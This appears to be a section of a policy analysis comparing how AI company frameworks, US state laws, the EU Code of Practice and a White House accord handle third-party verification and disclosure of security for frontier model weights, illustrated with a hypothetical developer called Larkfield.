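None of the 2025 frameworks from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI required a third party to confirm that a model's weights were secure before the model crossed a capability threshold. Microsoft's framework required stricter security for models with higher risk ratings. Amazon's framework cited third-party design reviews as evidence but didn't promise a new review for each dangerous model.

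DeepMind's policy would be the easiest to turn into a test because it referred to RAND's security levels. xAI's would be the hardest because almost any security programme could count as "appropriate".

### State laws in the United States

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish a Framework and follow it. The Framework has to describe how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its protections work. The law doesn't set a level of security or require a particular outside check.

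The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its Framework. These rules give a published promise some legal force. Suppose Larkfield were a large Californian developer. Its Framework promises that criminal groups can't steal the weights, and in April they could have. The attorney general might have a case, but would first have to learn about the gap, and the law doesn't assign anyone to look for it.

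The law also gives developers an incentive to make vague security commitments. If a developer promises to stop specific attackers, others can show that it broke that promise, which is hardly ever possible if it promises only "appropriate" security. Lawyers will therefore tend to prefer the vaguer wording, even though a verifier can test only the specific promise.

SB 53 is clearer about redaction than either company's policy. Developers may redact the documents they publish under the law only when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason. Anthropic's policy also lists reasons for redaction, but it leaves room for others. Under SB 53, developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted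 original for five years.

Keeping the original gives a developer a reason to redact honestly, because an investigator may one day compare it with the redacted version. But the rule applies only to documents that the law requires. If Larkfield hired a verifier voluntarily and published nothing, SB 53 would not require it to release a redacted report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, published on the legal site Mondaq in April 2026. The amended act follows California's approach of making developers publish a Framework and keep to it. It is likely to have the same strength, that developers' promises become enforceable, and the same weakness, that developers write those promises themselves.

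Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, starting in 2028. How much these will reveal about containment depends on what each company's framework promises. An auditor checking whether Larkfield followed its Framework would pass the company if the document merely listed its five measures, but would have to find out how well they work if it promised that ten skilled hackers with $1 million would fail. Annual audits are also infrequent for security that can change in an afternoon, as Larkfield's did when it compressed its model.

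Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned third-party verifiers. SB 813, backed by the nonprofit Fathom, proposed that the state recognise private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits. This protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with a way for the public to report misconduct. As introduced, neither bill required developers to have their containment verified. Such a requirement would quickly expose a shortage of trustworthy verifiers, which a register would help to address.

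### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to define a security goal that names the kinds of attackers their protections should withstand, including outsiders and insiders. They must then adopt measures that meet the goal. A verifier can test this kind of containment requirement, and the Code's security appendix includes independent external reviews as one way to gain assurance. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance.

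The Code has stricter requirements for outside testing of models than for outside testing of security. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test their models for dangerous abilities, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer searched in time and found nobody qualified. The developer may therefore be the only one to verify that a model's weights are secure, even when an outside evaluator has found the model dangerous.

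The public sees much less than the regulator. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full Framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove details whose release would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information.

*OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves as the company's public summary under the Code and its Framework under SB 53. It lists encryption, approval by several people, limits on the rate of access and continuous monitoring as protections for unreleased weights. It says that outside assessments, including attack exercises, SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification, help to validate the controls, but it doesn't say which outside attackers the controls should stop. If OpenAI has set a precise security goal, the AI Office may know it, but the public can't compare the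 company's security with it.

Under the document, when OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may stop holding. A verifier would welcome this record, and Larkfield's verifier attached three conditions to its finding for the same purpose. OpenAI also decides at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, although it may skip the update if their abilities have not materially changed or a better model is less than a month away. OpenAI could therefore leave the report unchanged after a server change that did not affect the model's abilities, unless it had reason to think that the change undermined the case for accepting the risk.

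### The White House accord and OpenAI's proposal

The Associated Press reported at the signing in September 2026 that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI described it as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Containment measures are ordinarily considered safety controls, so an audit under the accord could include them. But the four embedded assessments that OpenAI cites to support its commitments do not cover theft of model weights. thezvi considers it plausible that OpenAI is complying with the accord, which shows how little the accord requires.

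On 30 November 2026 OpenAI went further in an essay on human control of AI, proposing that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, under industry-wide standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The principle is also right for containment, because it requires proof before a threshold is passed. But it is a proposal, and OpenAI has not said that an outsider would judge the proof or that the safeguards would include security against theft.

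### Proof of sufficiency or adherence to a policy

| Text | Outside check | Compared with | What the public gets | Grounds for redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Review of a Risk Report, if two conditions hold or the Trust asks | The report's own reasoning | The report and, unless the review is private, the reviewer's opinion | Law and contracts, business secrets, public safety, privacy, others |
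| OpenAI's Framework, April 2025 | Regular security audits for High models | Security standards and threats that OpenAI identifies | A summary | Intellectual property and safety, as examples |
| California's SB 53 | None in particular | The developer's own Framework | The Framework and reports on new models | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws |
| EU Code of Practice | Security reviews as one form of assurance, evaluators for most new models | The developer's own security goal | Summaries, where needed | Protection of security measures, commercial secrets |
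| White House accord | An external auditor | The company's safety controls | Left to each company | Left to each company |

California's law and Anthropic's annual procedural review check whether a company did what it said it would do, so a company with modest promises can pass. The EU Code goes further by requiring the measures to meet a stated goal, but the developer chooses that goal and outsiders may not see it. OpenAI's Framework requires a finding that the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's own staff make that finding. Its auditors contribute evidence on the safeguards' robustness, which could be very good if OpenAI agreed with them on a demanding threat to test against and published that threat.

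Anthropic's external reviewers may say publicly that they find the company's argument that its measures are sufficient unconvincing. No other text in the table gives outsiders that right so clearly. But the reviewers judge a written argument, usually after the model is in use, and a dangerous model can fall outside the review requirement.

Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests that independent auditors or standards bodies could do this by voluntary agreement until governments take on that role. Larkfield's verifier had that kind of authority only because Larkfield had agreed to it in a contract.
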